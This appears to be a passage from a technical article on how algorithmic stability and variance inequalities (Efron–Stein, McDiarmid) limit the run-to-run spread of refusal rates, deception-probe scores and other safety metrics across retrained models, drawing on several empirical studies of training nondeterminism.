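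Replace-one stability does not imply leave-one-out stability. Suppose a training method produces a chatbot that refuses everything when the number of training examples, n, is even and complies with everything when n is odd. Replacing an example has no effect on the chatbot, but removing one reverses its behaviour. Ross and Bagnell (2011), in *Stability Conditions for Online Learnability*, describe the two families as incomparable in general. Many leave-one-out definitions, including the ones they list, cover only the loss on the removed example, while the triangle argument also needs a limit on the change at other examples.

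### Average and worst-case versions

Δ(z) denotes the leave-one-out change at z. Bousquet and Elisseeff's main definitions differ in which examples they cover and whether they average Δ(z).

| Version | Requirement | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis stability | E[Δ(z)] ≤ β for each i | The average change on a new example is small |
| Pointwise hypothesis stability | E[Δ(zᵢ)] ≤ β for each i | The average change on the removed example is small |
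| Uniform stability | Δ(z) ≤ β for every S, i and z | The change is always small |

E is the average over random training sets and, in the top row, also over new examples. Uniform stability implies both of the average versions, neither of which implies the other.

A nearest-neighbour filter shows how much the three can differ. It labels each new request harmful or harmless by copying the label of the most similar training request, so each of the n training requests decides the labels of 1/n of new requests on average. *Stability of Randomized Learning Algorithms* (Elisseeff, Evgeniou and Pontil, 2005) shows that removing one training request therefore changes the labels of at most 1/n of new requests on average. With 1,000 training requests, that limit is 0.001.

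The change on the removed request itself can be much larger. The filter always labels its own training requests correctly, but a filter trained without a given request mislabels it as often as any new request. If that happens 10% of the time, the pointwise value is 0.10. The uniform value is 1, because for some training set, removing one request flips the label of some request.

Bousquet and Elisseeff point out that when the loss is always 0 or 1, uniform stability can only be 0 or 1 too. This is a problem for refusals, which evaluators usually count as yes or no. One solution is to measure the probability that a model refuses, since chatbots sample their answers at random. Feldman and Vondrak (2018), in *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, state their results for any number between 0 and 1 that depends on a training set and a test case, which includes a refusal probability.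 For example, if removing a training example lowers the probability of refusing a request from 0.92 to 0.90, the change is 0.02.

Probabilities don't help when the method has a tipping point. Suppose 1,001 annotators vote on whether a chatbot should refuse a type of request, and the method trains the chatbot to follow the majority. If the vote is 501 to 500 for refusing, changing one vote can switch the chatbot from always refusing to always complying. The largest replace-one change is therefore 1, however many annotators there are.

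Such a switch is unlikely, though. If annotators in general are evenly divided, the other 1,000 votes tie with a probability of about 2.5%, and the old and new votes differ half the time, so replacing a vote changes the chatbot's behaviour with a probability of about 1.3%. If 60% of annotators favour refusing, the probability is below one in ten billion. *Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues, 2010) uses a majority rule of this kind as an example of a rule that is stable on average but not uniformly. The chance that removing one example changes its output shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, but for any n there are training sets where one removal does change it.

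*Bagging Provides Assumption-free Stability* (Soloff, Barber and Willett, 2024) uses an intermediate definition. For every training set and every test case, removing one training example may change the prediction by more than ε for at most a fraction δ of the examples. With 1,000 examples, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, at most ten examples may each change the chance of refusing a given request by more than five percentage points when removed. This allows a few influential examples but still rules out the majority method, because after a vote of 501 to 500, removing any of the 501 leaves a tie.

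A model's answers to individual requests can change while its refusal rate stays the same. Error stability, a definition Michael Kearns and Dana Ron introduced in 1999, limits only the change in the average loss. Limiting the average size of the individual changes in loss also limits the change in the average loss, but the reverse is not true.

### Stability and overfitting

Learning theorists first studied stability to find out how well a method's performance on its training data predicts its performance on new data. In 1978, William Rogers and Terry Wagner showed that sensitivity to single examples controls the variance of the leave-one-out error, the average loss on each example when the method trains without it. They applied this to nearest-neighbour rules, which can fit so many patterns that theories based on the number of possible patterns give no useful guarantees for them. Luc Devroye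 and Wagner extended the work to other local rules in 1979. Kearns and Ron then linked stability to those older theories, and Bousquet and Elisseeff introduced uniform stability, which gave much stronger guarantees. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues later proved, for a very general class of problems, that a problem is learnable exactly when some stable method comes close to minimising the training loss as the data grows.

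The idea became central because of an exact link to overfitting, the gap between a model's loss on new data and its loss on its training data:

E[test loss − training loss] = E[ℓ(A(S), z′) − ℓ(A(Sⁱ), z′)]

The identity follows from comparing the test loss with the training loss. The expected test loss is E[ℓ(A(S), z′)], the average loss on a fresh example z′ that the model did not train on. The set Sⁱ contains z′ and, like S, is a random set of n examples, so E[ℓ(A(Sⁱ), z′)] is the average loss on an example that the model did train on, which is the expected training loss. Subtracting one from the other gives the identity. This assumes that the order of the examples makes no difference. If it does, averaging over all positions i gives the same result, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show.

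The right-hand side is the average drop in the loss on z′ when z′ is included in the training set. For the nearest-neighbour filter, the error on a new request falls from 10% to zero once that request is in the training set. The gap between the filter's test and training error is also 10 percentage points.

If no replacement changes the loss by more than γ, the expected gap is therefore at most γ, though the gap in a single run can be larger. For a loss between 0 and 1, with γ = 0.01 and n = 1,000, the earlier theory limits the root-mean-square gap to about 0.25. Feldman and Vondrak's bound on the mean squared gap, 16γ² + 2/n, lowers this limit to 0.06.

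These results concern overfitting, not the spread between training runs, and a method can overfit badly with almost no spread. For example, a filter that blocks only exact copies of the harmful requests in its training set makes no errors on those requests but misses practically every new one, so the gap between its training error and its error on new requests is about as large as it can be. Retraining the filter on new data barely changes its score on new requests, because every version misses practically all of them.

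The opposite can also happen, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give an example that fits the annotators' votes. The method follows the majority when it is clear. When the vote is close, which with 1,000 votes means within 2.6 points of 50%, the chatbot refuses if the number of votes for refusing is odd and complies if it is even. If annotators are evenly divided, at least half of all training sets have a close vote, and removing any single vote for refusing then reverses the chatbot's behaviour.

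This method hardly overfits. Suppose the loss is the share of annotators who disagree with the chatbot. Among annotators in general, the loss is 50% whether the chatbot refuses or complies, and in a close vote the training loss is within 2.6 points of that. But the refusal rate can be 0% in one run and 100% in the next. Safety benchmarks rarely measure the loss that a model was trained to minimise, so a small gap between training and test loss is poor evidence that a safety score will be similar after retraining. To put a limit on how much the score varies between runs, one has to combine the possible effects of all n examples on the score itself.

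### A bound for linear probes

For some methods, theorists can calculate uniform stability in advance. One is the regularised linear probe, the kind that researchers use to detect deception. Fitting it means choosing the weights w that minimise

(1/n) Σ ℓ(w, zᵢ) + λ‖w‖²

where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector and λ sets the strength of the penalty on large weights. Bousquet and Elisseeff proved that if the loss is convex, meaning that it never curves downwards, removing one example changes the loss on any example by at most

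β = σ²κ²/(2λn)

Here σ is the most the loss can change per unit of change in the probe's output, and κ is the greatest length of an activation vector.

The bound comes from dividing a change in slope by a curvature. The penalty makes the objective curve upwards at a rate of at least 2λ in every direction. Removing one example, while still dividing the sum by n, changes the objective's slope by at most σκ/n. Its minimum therefore moves by at most σκ/(2λn). A shift in w changes the probe's output by at most κ times the size of the shift, and the loss by at most σκ times the size of the shift.

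With σ = κ = 1, λ = 0.1 and n = 1,000, the bound is 1/(2 × 0.1 × 1,000), or 0.005. Replacing an example can change the loss by at most twice that, or 0.01. Logistic regression has σ = 1, and κ = 1 holds if the researchers first scale every activation vector to a length of at most 1.

Removing one training example moves the output w·h for any response by at most 0.005. The probe's predicted probability of deception then moves by at most 0.00125, because the probability changes at most a quarter as fast as the output. A response can cross the alarm threshold only if its output was within 0.005 of the threshold. Two responses can swap places in the ranking only if their outputs were within 0.01 of each other, so the AUROC can change noticeably only if many responses are nearly tied.

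The bound rises from 0.005 to 0.5 if either activation vectors have lengths of up to 10 or λ falls to 0.001. It also depends on how the objective is written. Some versions sum the losses instead of averaging them, as Elisseeff and colleagues do in one example, and with a fixed penalty the bound then does not shrink as n grows. Writing the penalty as (λ/2)‖w‖² doubles the bound for the same λ.

The proof also covers only a probe without a separate constant term, while deception probes usually have one. Bousquet and Elisseeff left open whether an unpenalised constant could be included. Adding a fixed entry of 1 to every activation vector and penalising its weight like the others avoids the problem, though it makes κ slightly larger. The bound also holds only if the activations stay the same, so it applies to refitting a probe on one model but not to retraining the model.

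Stability alone does not make a method good. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) note in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* that the definition does not favour any particular kind of model. A method that produces a chatbot that refuses everything, whatever the training data, is perfectly stable. A very large λ also makes a probe extremely stable, but it does this by forcing the weights so close to zero that the probe can no longer tell honest responses from deceptive ones.

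### Training with a random seed

Most language model training also depends on a seed ξ, so the method produces A(S, ξ). Kearns and Ron's procedure drew new randomness each time it removed a training example. Elisseeff and colleagues argue that this adds instability unrelated to the data, and they propose two alternatives.

One is to use the same seed for both runs and average the size of the change:

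E|ℓ(A(S, ξ), z) − ℓ(A(S∖i, ξ), z)| ≤ β

The other is to average the loss over seeds before comparing, and to require a small difference for every S, i and z:

|E_ξ[ℓ(A(S, ξ), z)] − E_ξ[ℓ(A(S∖i, ξ), z)]| ≤ β

Ebtekar and colleagues describe uniform stability as the most common definition, and state it in this second form.

The two definitions can give very different values. Suppose that half of all seeds produce a model that refuses a certain request, with or without a particular training example, but that removing the example randomly changes which seeds those are. The average over seeds stays at 50%, so the change is zero by the second definition. With a shared seed, the two models disagree half the time, so the change is 0.5. Neural network training may well behave like this, since Kwok and colleagues found that tiny disturbances early in training made otherwise identical runs diverge.

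Even with the same seed, a program that shuffles 999 examples instead of 1,000 can put all of them in a different order. Elisseeff and colleagues avoid this by leaving an empty slot where the removed example was, so that the others keep their places. Replacing an example instead of removing it also avoids the problem, because n stays the same.

Neither definition covers the variation that comes from seeds alone. For example, a method could ignore its training data and use the seed to choose, with equal probability, between a chatbot that refuses every request and one that complies with every request. Removing a training example would never change the result for a given seed, or the average over seeds. The method would therefore be perfectly stable by both definitions, even though its refusal rate would have a standard deviation of 50 percentage points between runs.

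### Gradient descent

Neural networks learn by stochastic gradient descent or a variant of it. The training program picks one example or a small batch at random, works out which way to move the weights to reduce the loss on it, and takes a small step in that direction. In 2016, Moritz Hardt, Benjamin Recht and Yoram Singer proved that this procedure is uniformly stable when the loss is convex and smooth. If T steps have sizes α₁ to α_T, and the loss never changes by more than L per unit of change in the weights, then replacing one example changes the expected loss at any z by at most

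(2L²/n)(α₁ + … + α_T)

To see why, suppose we run the method on S and Sⁱ with the same seed and track the distance between the two sets of weights, which starts at zero. At each step, both runs pick the same position in the training set. With probability 1 − 1/n, that position holds the same example in both sets, and for a smooth convex loss and small enough steps, the update cannot increase the distance. With probability 1/n, the examples differ. Each update then moves the weights by at most αL, so the distance grows by at most 2αL. Summing over the steps, the expected distance is at most 2L/n times the sum of the step sizes, and multiplying by L bounds the expected change in the loss.

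With L = 1, n = 1,000 and steps of 0.01, the bound is 0.02 after one pass through the data and 0.2 after ten, so longer training weakens the guarantee. More data does not strengthen it if the number of passes and the step size stay the same, because the number of steps grows in proportion to n. Feldman and Vondrak note that limiting the sum of the step sizes keeps the method stable but also limits how well the model can fit its training data.

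The bound applies to a logistic probe trained this way, but not to a large language model, whose loss is not a convex function of its weights. Where the loss curves downwards, an identical step can move two models further apart. On the curve −w²/2, for example, a step of size 0.01 multiplies the distance between two values of w by 1.01, so after 1,000 steps the distance is about 21,000 times larger. On the convex curve w²/2, the same number of steps of that size would shrink the distance almost to zero.

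The other assumptions are doubtful too. In a deep network, each layer multiplies the output of the one before, so the loss can become steeper as the weights grow, and there is no useful fixed value of L. The proof also assumes plain gradient steps, but developers usually train language models with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's step according to earlier gradients. Hardt, Recht and Singer proved a weaker bound that does not need convexity, but it still requires a fixed L and step sizes that shrink at least as fast as 1/t, where t counts the steps. Language model training typically uses much larger steps than that for most of the run. The theory therefore gives no useful limit on how much one example can change a large language model, so researchers have to measure the effect by retraining.

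## How does that sensitivity limit the spread of scores across retrained models?

If replacing one of n training examples typically changes a model's score by c, then scores from entirely new training sets have a standard deviation of at most c√(n/2). This follows from the Efron–Stein inequality, a general theorem about quantities that depend on many independent inputs. The bound covers only variation from the data, and the random seed adds more. With thousands of training examples, the bound guarantees a steady score only if replacing one example barely changes it.

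### The data part and the seed part

Write ḡ(S) for the fixed-data method score, the average of g(S, ξ) over seeds for one training set S. The law of total variance splits the retraining variance into two parts:

Var(g) = Var_S(ḡ(S)) + E_S[Var_ξ(g(S, ξ))]

The first term, the data part, is the variance of the seed-averaged score across training sets. The second, the seed part, is the variance across seeds on the same training set, averaged over training sets.

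Suppose half of all training sets give an average refusal rate of 85%, the other half give 91%, and changing the seed on any of them produces a standard deviation of 4 points. Each average is 3 points from the overall mean, so the data contributes 3² = 9 to the variance and the seeds contribute 4² = 16. The total variance is 25, which is a standard deviation of 5 points. A group that reruns one training set with many seeds would measure only the 4 points that come from the seeds. *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks* (2018) splits the variance of a network's predictions in the same way.

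Some variation depends on the seed and the training set together, because a seed that gives a safe model on one training set may give an unsafe one on another. Averaging over seeds removes this interaction from ḡ(S), so the formula counts it in the seed part. An experiment that fixes the seed and changes the data would also count it, so the variances measured by changing only the seed and only the data can add up to more than the total.

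Jordan found an extreme case of this within the seed part, where fixing two of the three sources of randomness removed almost none of the variation in image classifiers' test accuracy. The three sources were the initial weights, the order of the data, and random alterations to the images. The standard deviation was 0.160 points when all three varied, and 0.158 points across 4,000 runs in which only the initial weights varied.

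Stability to changes in the data can limit only the part of the variation that comes from the data. For the method that ignores its data and uses the seed to decide between refusing and complying, that part is zero and all the variation comes from the seed.

### The Efron–Stein inequality

Bradley Efron and Charles Stein published the inequality in 1981, and Michael Steele generalised it in 1986. *Concentration of Measure Inequalities and Their Communication and Information-Theoretic Applications* (Raginsky and Sason, 2015) gives a short proof that works by revealing the training examples one at a time.

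Before anyone sees an example, the best prediction of ḡ(S) is its average over all training sets, which is the method score. Call this M₀. Let Mₖ be the average of ḡ(S) given the first k examples, with the rest still random. Once all n examples are known, Mₙ is ḡ(S) itself. If Dₖ = Mₖ − Mₖ₋₁ is the change in the prediction when example k appears, then

ḡ(S) − M₀ = D₁ + D₂ + … + Dₙ

These changes are uncorrelated. Whatever the earlier examples were, the expected value of Dₖ is zero, because Mₖ₋₁ is already the average of all the values that Mₖ could take. The variance of the sum is therefore the sum of the variances:

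Var_S(ḡ(S)) = E[D₁²] + E[D₂²] + … + E[Dₙ²]

The next step compares Dₖ with the effect of example k when all the other examples are known. Let Eₖ[ḡ(S)] be the average score over possible choices of example k, with the other n − 1 examples fixed. Averaging the difference ḡ(S) − Eₖ[ḡ(S)] over the examples after k gives exactly Dₖ. The square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares, so

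E[Dₖ²] ≤ E[(ḡ(S) − Eₖ[ḡ(S)])²]

The right-hand side is the average variance that comes from redrawing example k alone. The variance of any random quantity is half the average squared difference between two independent draws of it. Here the two draws are the scores for S and for Sᵏ, which has a fresh example in position k. Substituting this and adding up over all the examples gives the Efron–Stein inequality:

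Var_S(ḡ(S)) ≤ ½ Σᵢ E[(ḡ(S) − ḡ(Sⁱ))²]

If the root-mean-square change (the square root of the average squared change) is c for every example, the right-hand side is nc²/2, so the standard deviation is at most c√(n/2). This limit grows with √n instead of n because the effects of independent examples partly cancel. The theorem holds for any score that depends on the training set, including a refusal rate on a fixed benchmark or a probe's AUROC.

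Suppose a method trains on 10,000 examples, and replacing one of them typically changes the result on one prompt in a 500-prompt benchmark. The score then changes by 1/500, or 0.002, the smallest change possible when each prompt is scored as refused or not. The limit on the standard deviation is 0.002 × √5,000 = 0.141, or about 14 percentage points. To guarantee a standard deviation of at most one point, at least 199 out of 200 replacements would have to leave the score unchanged, and the remaining one could change the result on only one prompt.

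### A limit from leave-one-out stability

Luo and Barber derive a similar limit from the effect of removing an example. They define β₂ as the root-mean-square change in a model's loss on a fresh test case when one training example is removed, taking the largest value over the n positions. Their Proposition 1 covers deterministic methods, which have no random seed. For these, the root-mean-square gap between the loss version of the model score and that of the method score is at most

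√n × β₂

The proof follows the Efron–Stein argument but replaces its last step. A score's variance is at most its average squared distance from any fixed number. With the other examples fixed, the score of the model trained without example k is also fixed, because it does not depend on example k. Redrawing example k therefore produces a variance of at most β₂², and the n examples together contribute at most nβ₂².

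The proposition leaves out random seeds, but the same steps work for the seed-averaged score if both runs in each comparison use the same seed. √n × β₂ then limits only the part of the spread that comes from the data, and the part that comes from the seeds has to be added.

To guarantee a standard deviation of one percentage point, β₂ can be at most 0.01/√n.

| Training examples | Largest β₂ that guarantees one point |
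|---|---|
| 100 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 0.0003 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 |

For some methods, each example matters less as the training set grows. For the regularised linear probe with λ = 0.1, removing an example changes the loss by at most 5/n, so the standard deviation of the average loss is at most 5/√n. This bound is 0.16 with 1,000 examples and 0.016 with 100,000. More generally, if β₂ shrinks faster than 1/√n, the gap between model score and method score approaches zero as n grows, and testing one model becomes enough to evaluate the method. Luo and Barber note that even fairly simple methods are often much less stable than this.

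Proposition 1 is especially hard to satisfy when the loss is either 0 or 1, as it usually is for refusals. The squared change is then 1 if the result flips and 0 if it doesn't, so β₂ is the square root of the share of flips. A β₂ of 0.0001 means one flip in 100 million combinations of removed example and test prompt.

Suppose that removing one of the 10,000 examples flips the result on one prompt of the 500-prompt benchmark 1 time in 200, and otherwise changes nothing. Then one in 100,000 combinations of a removed example and a prompt flips, so β₂ is 0.0032 and the proposition gives a limit of 32 points. Applying the same proof directly to the refusal rate gives 1.4 points. This limit is much lower because the calculation averages over the prompts before squaring, so a flip on one prompt counts as a change of only 0.002. For a claim about refusal rates, it is therefore better to measure an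 example's effect on the whole benchmark score.

### A limit on rare, extreme scores

A standard deviation only weakly limits how often extreme scores occur. If it is one point, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees that at least 95% of training sets give a score within 4.5 points of the average. For a 99.99% guarantee, the margin is 100 points, which places no limit on a refusal rate because refusal rates lie between 0% and 100%.

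McDiarmid's inequality gives a much stronger guarantee under a stronger assumption. Suppose no replacement can ever change the score by more than c, whatever the training set. Then the probability that the score differs from its average by t or more is at most

2 exp(−2t²/(nc²))

Uniform stability gives such a c, because if replacing an example changes the loss on every test case by at most γ, it also changes the average loss by at most γ. If the training method uses a random seed, the same reasoning applies to losses averaged over seeds.

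With n = 10,000 and c = 0.0002, the inequality implies that at least 95% of training sets produce a score within 2.7 points of the average, and at least 99.99% produce one within 4.5 points. Under the same assumption, Raginsky and Sason show that the standard deviation is at most c√n/2, which here is one point. If c is 0.002, or one prompt in 500, all three bounds are ten times larger.

McDiarmid's inequality gives no useful bound for methods with a tipping point, such as the chatbot that follows the majority of 1,001 annotators, because c is 1. Efron–Stein can help because it depends on how likely a reversal is. When 60% of annotators favour refusing, the probability of a reversal is below one in ten billion, so the standard deviation of the refusal rate is at most √(½ × 1,001 × 10⁻¹⁰), or about 0.02 percentage points.

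Learning theorists have mostly used McDiarmid's inequality to study overfitting. Bousquet and Elisseeff applied it to the gap between training loss and test loss, which changes by at most 2γ + 1/n when one training example is replaced. Feldman and Vondrak proved tighter limits on that gap, and Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy improved them further in *Sharper Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (2019). These later results show that the gap stays small, up to logarithmic factors, even when γ is as large as 1/√n. But the test score can still vary when the gap is small, as the earlier example of close votes showed.

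The score can vary widely even when the method is uniformly stable. Suppose 10,000 annotators, drawn from an evenly divided population, vote on whether a chatbot should refuse requests. The chatbot then refuses every request with the same probability, which is 50% plus one percentage point for each vote to refuse above 5,000, or minus one point for each vote below, with limits at 0% and 100%. Changing one vote changes this probability by at most 0.01, which is 1/√n for n = 10,000 votes. If the loss is the probability of complying, it is the same for every request, so training and test loss are exactly equal. But the number of votes to refuse has a standard deviation of 50, so the refusal rate has a standard deviation of about 36 percentage points across training sets.

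### When the limit is exact and when it is loose

The Efron–Stein limit is exact when the score is a sum or average of independent contributions. An example is the average of 1,000 annotators' ratings of one reply as safe (1) or unsafe (0). If 70% of all annotators would call the reply safe, replacing one annotator with another chosen at random changes that rating with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42, and a changed rating moves the average by 0.001. The inequality therefore gives a variance of at most ½ × 1,000 × 0.42 × 0.001² = 0.00021. This equals the true variance, 0.7 × 0.3/1,000, and corresponds to a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points.

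The limit becomes loose when the effect of one example depends on the others. As an extreme case, suppose each of 10,000 annotators is equally likely to vote either way, and a chatbot refuses everything if the number of votes for refusing is odd and complies with everything if it is even. Each replacement has a 50% chance of changing the vote and reversing the behaviour. The inequality gives a variance of at most ½ × 10,000 × 0.5 = 2,500, but the true variance is 0.25, because the chatbot has a 50% chance of refusing everything. Replacing a second vote can cancel the effect of replacing the first, and the inequality does not include this cancellation.

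*A Bernstein-type inequality for functions of bounded interaction* (Maurer, 2017) shows that if replacing one example never changes the effect of replacing another by more than d, the Efron–Stein limit exceeds the true variance by at most n²d²/4. With n = 10,000 and d = 0.000001, the excess is at most 0.000025. If the Efron–Stein limit on the standard deviation is one percentage point, the true standard deviation is then between 0.87 and 1 point. So when interactions are this weak, measuring the effects of replacing single examples also gives a lower limit on the variation.

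An average score can stay steady across retrained models while the answers to particular prompts change a lot. Suppose each of 500 prompts has its own topic, the model's answer depends on the one training example about that topic, and half of the possible examples on each topic teach the model to refuse. Replacing a randomly chosen one of the 10,000 training examples with another on the same topic has a 1 in 20,000 chance of flipping a given answer. With an entirely new training set, each answer has a 50% chance of being a refusal. The refusal rate still has a standard deviation of only √(0.25/500), or 2.2 points, because the changes mostly cancel. A developer worried about one dangerous request should therefore apply the inequality to the refusal probability for that request.

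The inequality also requires the training examples to be independent. If 100 annotators each write 100 nearly identical examples, the 10,000 examples contain only about 100 independent pieces of information. If a score averages the contributions of all the examples, treating them as independent would make its calculated standard deviation about ten times too small. Researchers can avoid this error by treating each annotator's batch as one example and replacing it with a batch from a new annotator.

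How researchers choose replacements also matters. *The Efron-Stein inequality for identically distributed pairs* (Baslingker and Virág, 2026) shows that the inequality still limits the effect of replacing every example if each old example and its replacement could trade places without changing any probabilities. Two random paraphrases of the same request meet this condition.

Without that condition, the inequality can underestimate the squared change by a factor of up to n. To illustrate Baslingker and Virág's counterexample, suppose each example is a random time on a clock, its replacement is one minute later, and the score depends on the sum of the times. The original and the replacement are each equally likely to be any time, but every replacement shifts the sum in the same direction, so the small changes add up instead of cancelling. Researchers who test stability by rewriting examples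 according to a fixed rule, such as making each request more formal, could likewise underestimate the effect of rewriting them all.

### Estimating the data part from subsamples

The most direct way to estimate how much of the spread comes from the training data is to collect several separate training sets, train on each with several seeds, and compare the average scores. Few groups have enough data for this, so they usually train on random subsets of one training set instead. Because the subsets overlap, the scores vary less than they would with fresh data.

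If each run uses m of the n examples, two subsets share on average a fraction m/n of their examples. For a score that averages independent contributions, multiplying the variance between subsets by m/(n − m) gives the variance for fresh training sets of size n. The table shows what a group would measure if the true standard deviation were 3 points.

| Share of the data in each run | Standard deviation between runs | Multiply the variance by |
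|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.0 points | 1 |
| 80% | 1.5 points | 4 |
| 90% | 1.0 point | 9 |
| 99% | 0.3 points | 99 |

Without the correction, a group that trained on subsets containing 90% of the data would report a third of the true spread. The jackknife, an older method, is the extreme case of training on subsets. It uses n training runs, each leaving out a different example, and its correction factor is n − 1.

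A large factor also multiplies seed noise. Suppose the seed has a standard deviation of 2 points and each 90% subset gets only one run. The variance between runs is 5, with 1 from the choice of subset and 4 from the seed. Multiplying by 9 gives 45, or a standard deviation of 6.7 points instead of 3. To avoid this, the group can train several seeds per subset and subtract the remaining seed noise before multiplying. With a jackknife on 10,000 examples, the same seed noise alone would produce an estimated standard deviation of about 200 points, so the jackknife is impractical for most neural networks.

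The same problem occurs with random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees grown on resampled data. *Confidence Intervals for Random Forests* (2013) shows that the jackknife overestimates variance when the forest has too few trees, because it adds up the squares of noisy quantities. *Bias, Consistency, and Alternative Perspectives of the Infinitesimal Jackknife* (2021) reports that a related estimator also overestimates variance in practice.

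Even without seed noise, the correction can fail if examples interact strongly. In *Jackknife Variance Estimation for Hájek-Dominated Generalized U-Statistics*, Juergens (2025) studied a broad class of estimators that average over subsamples, including random forests. For these, Juergens proved that the jackknife and versions that leave out several examples give accurate variances for large samples if the separate effects of single examples account for nearly all the variance and some technical conditions hold. The chatbot that refuses when the number of votes is odd doesn't meet the condition on separate effects. Random 90% subsets of its votes would give the correct standard deviation of about 50 points, and the correction would raise it to 150.

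Training on half of the data avoids both kinds of inflation, because the factor is 1. But each model then learns from only n/2 examples, so the scores may differ from those of models trained on all n. The estimate also relies on the variance halving when the amount of data doubles, as it does for an average.

*Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning via Structured Orthogonal Initialization* (2026) compares the two sources of variation in a medical classifier. Changing only the order of the training data gave a standard deviation of 0.005 across 20 runs. Changing the data gave 0.012 in a three-fold cross-validation, where each of three models trains on two thirds of the data and is tested on the remaining third. If the two sources were independent, the data would account for 85% of their combined variance.

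The data figure is very uncertain, with a 95% interval of about 0.006 to 0.075 from three runs. Any two training sets shared half their examples, which makes the figure too low, but each model had a different test set, which makes it too high. When the data was ordered another way, the standard deviation across folds was 0.031 instead of 0.012. The paper interprets this as an interaction between data and order, but with only three folds, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

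## What happens to measured safety when one training example changes?

Replacing one ordinary example early in a neural network's training can probably change its safety score about as much as a new random seed would. Training amplifies tiny differences, so almost any alteration can lead to a different model, and the example's content usually matters little. However, examples chosen for their effect can move a model's behaviour in a predictable direction.

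### Tiny changes early in training

In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) measured how much each source of randomness contributes to the variation between runs. For each source, they trained a small image classifier 100 times on CIFAR-10 and kept everything else fixed. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.23 percentage points when only the initial weights changed, 0.25 when only the order of the data changed, 0.22 when only rounding in the graphics software changed, and 0.26 when all the sources changed together.

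Summers and Dinneen then changed one weight in the first layer by the smallest amount the computer could store, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. In one pair of runs that differed only in this change, accuracy differed by 10.4 points after three passes through the data and by 0.1 points at the end. Over many runs, this change produced roughly as much variation as any other source. They conclude that the source hardly matters, because any change to the weights sets off the same instability.

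Jordan repeated the experiment and counted how often two networks gave different answers for the same test image. After short training, networks that started with one slightly altered weight disagreed on 7.0 to 7.5% of images, compared with about 8.5% for networks with entirely different seeds. After long training, the two figures were almost the same.

To find out when training is this sensitive, Kwok and colleagues copied a network at different points in training, changed the weights of one copy once, and trained both copies on the same data in the same order. At the very start of training, changing a single weight led the copies to solutions so different that averaging their weights produced a network with a much higher loss than either. The same change had much less effect 0.5% of the way through training, and after the halfway point only very large changes had any effect. Pretrained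 networks were far less sensitive, although some language models became more sensitive with longer pretraining.

The effect of a swapped example therefore probably depends on when the model first trains on it. Pretraining often uses each document only once, so swapping a document near the end may change little. Summers and Dinneen's results suggest a longer sensitive period, since accuracy varied nearly as much when they kept the first 50 of 500 passes identical. But they added new randomness at every later step, whereas Kwok and colleagues disturbed the network only once, which is closer to swapping a single document.

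### Pretraining again from the same seed

The best evidence about safety comes from Chang and colleagues, who pretrained one of their 1-billion-parameter models twice more from its original seed. Each new run started from the same initial weights and used the same data in the same order, so only the computers, software and rounding could differ. Chang and colleagues then gave every model the same safety training, with four post-training seeds, and compared which jailbreaks worked.

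| What two models have in common | Correlation between their non-refusal rates |
|---|---|
| One pretraining run | 0.985 |
| The pretraining seed and data, but not the run | 0.844 |
| The pretraining data only | 0.814 |

Sharing a seed closed less than a fifth of the gap between separate runs and a shared run. Different hardware was not the main reason the rest of the gap remained. The two new runs used the same kind of graphics processor and correlated at 0.851 with each other, only slightly higher than the 0.839 correlation between the first of them and the original run. Chance could explain a difference that small.

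Chang and colleagues also trained two models, each combining the initial weights of one released model with the data order of another. The correlation was 0.822 between models that shared only their initial weights, 0.822 between models that shared only their data order, and 0.823 between models that shared neither. For both kinds of sharing, the 95% intervals exclude effects larger than about 0.01 in either direction.

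These results come from one data recipe, and the intervals account only for variation from the choice of prompts. The results describe which jailbreaks work, not how often a model refuses overall. Still, they agree with the experiments on image classifiers. Chang and colleagues cite earlier studies, including a 2022 paper by Zhuang and colleagues, in which runs diverged even with every seed fixed.

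Swapping one pretraining document changes the weights more than a rounding error does, so if rounding alone can produce what is effectively a new pretraining run, an early swap probably can too. Swapping a post-training example should change the pattern of successful jailbreaks less, because even reordering all the examples left the patterns correlated at 0.984. It could still shift the average refusal rate, which varied by about 2 points between post-training seeds.

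### Removing one example and retraining

*Leave-one-out Unfairness* (2021) reports direct tests of removing one training example. The researchers trained small networks on several datasets, then removed one example and retrained with the same seed and with random variation in GPU arithmetic switched off. They repeated this for up to 100 different examples per dataset.

About 7% of people got a different prediction after at least one of the removals when networks predicted creditworthiness, and about 10% did when networks predicted income. Linear models trained on the same records changed far fewer predictions, and nearly all of those had been close to the decision threshold. This fits the theory, which guarantees stability for a regularised linear probe but gives no useful guarantee for a deep network.

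The largest effect came from a network that predicts whether two photographs show the same person. Removing one of its 13,000 training photographs changed 12% of its predictions, while accuracy changed by less than two percentage points. For one pair of clearly different people, the network's confidence in a match fell from 0.84 to 0.07. The training program still drew pairs of faces at random, so some predictions might have changed even without the removal, but a smaller test with fixed pairs gave similar results.

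A small gap between training and test performance did not prevent these changes. The gap was about 25 points for the creditworthiness network and about 3 for the income network, yet the income network had the larger share of affected people. When the researchers trained the income network to resist deliberately altered inputs, the gap fell to about zero, but the share of affected people rose to about 25%.

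Fixing the seed makes such a comparison repeatable, but it does not show that the removed person's data caused the difference in any useful sense. Changing the last digit of one weight might have flipped as many predictions. A good control is therefore to retrain on the full data with a similarly meaningless change, and to attribute to the removed data only the difference beyond what the control produces.

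### What this does to the Efron–Stein limit

If training is so sensitive that replacing any one example, with the seed fixed, amounts to drawing a new run, then the old and new scores are independent draws with the same standard deviation, σ. Their root-mean-square difference, whose square appears in the Efron–Stein inequality, is then √2 × σ. This value is calculated from the assumption, and nobody has measured it directly.

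For σ, we can use Chang and colleagues' 3.44 points, which covers both pretraining and post-training seeds. The typical replace-one change is then 4.9 points. With n = 10,000 examples, the Efron–Stein limit on the standard deviation is

√2 × 3.44 × √(10,000/2) = 3.44 × √10,000 = 344 points

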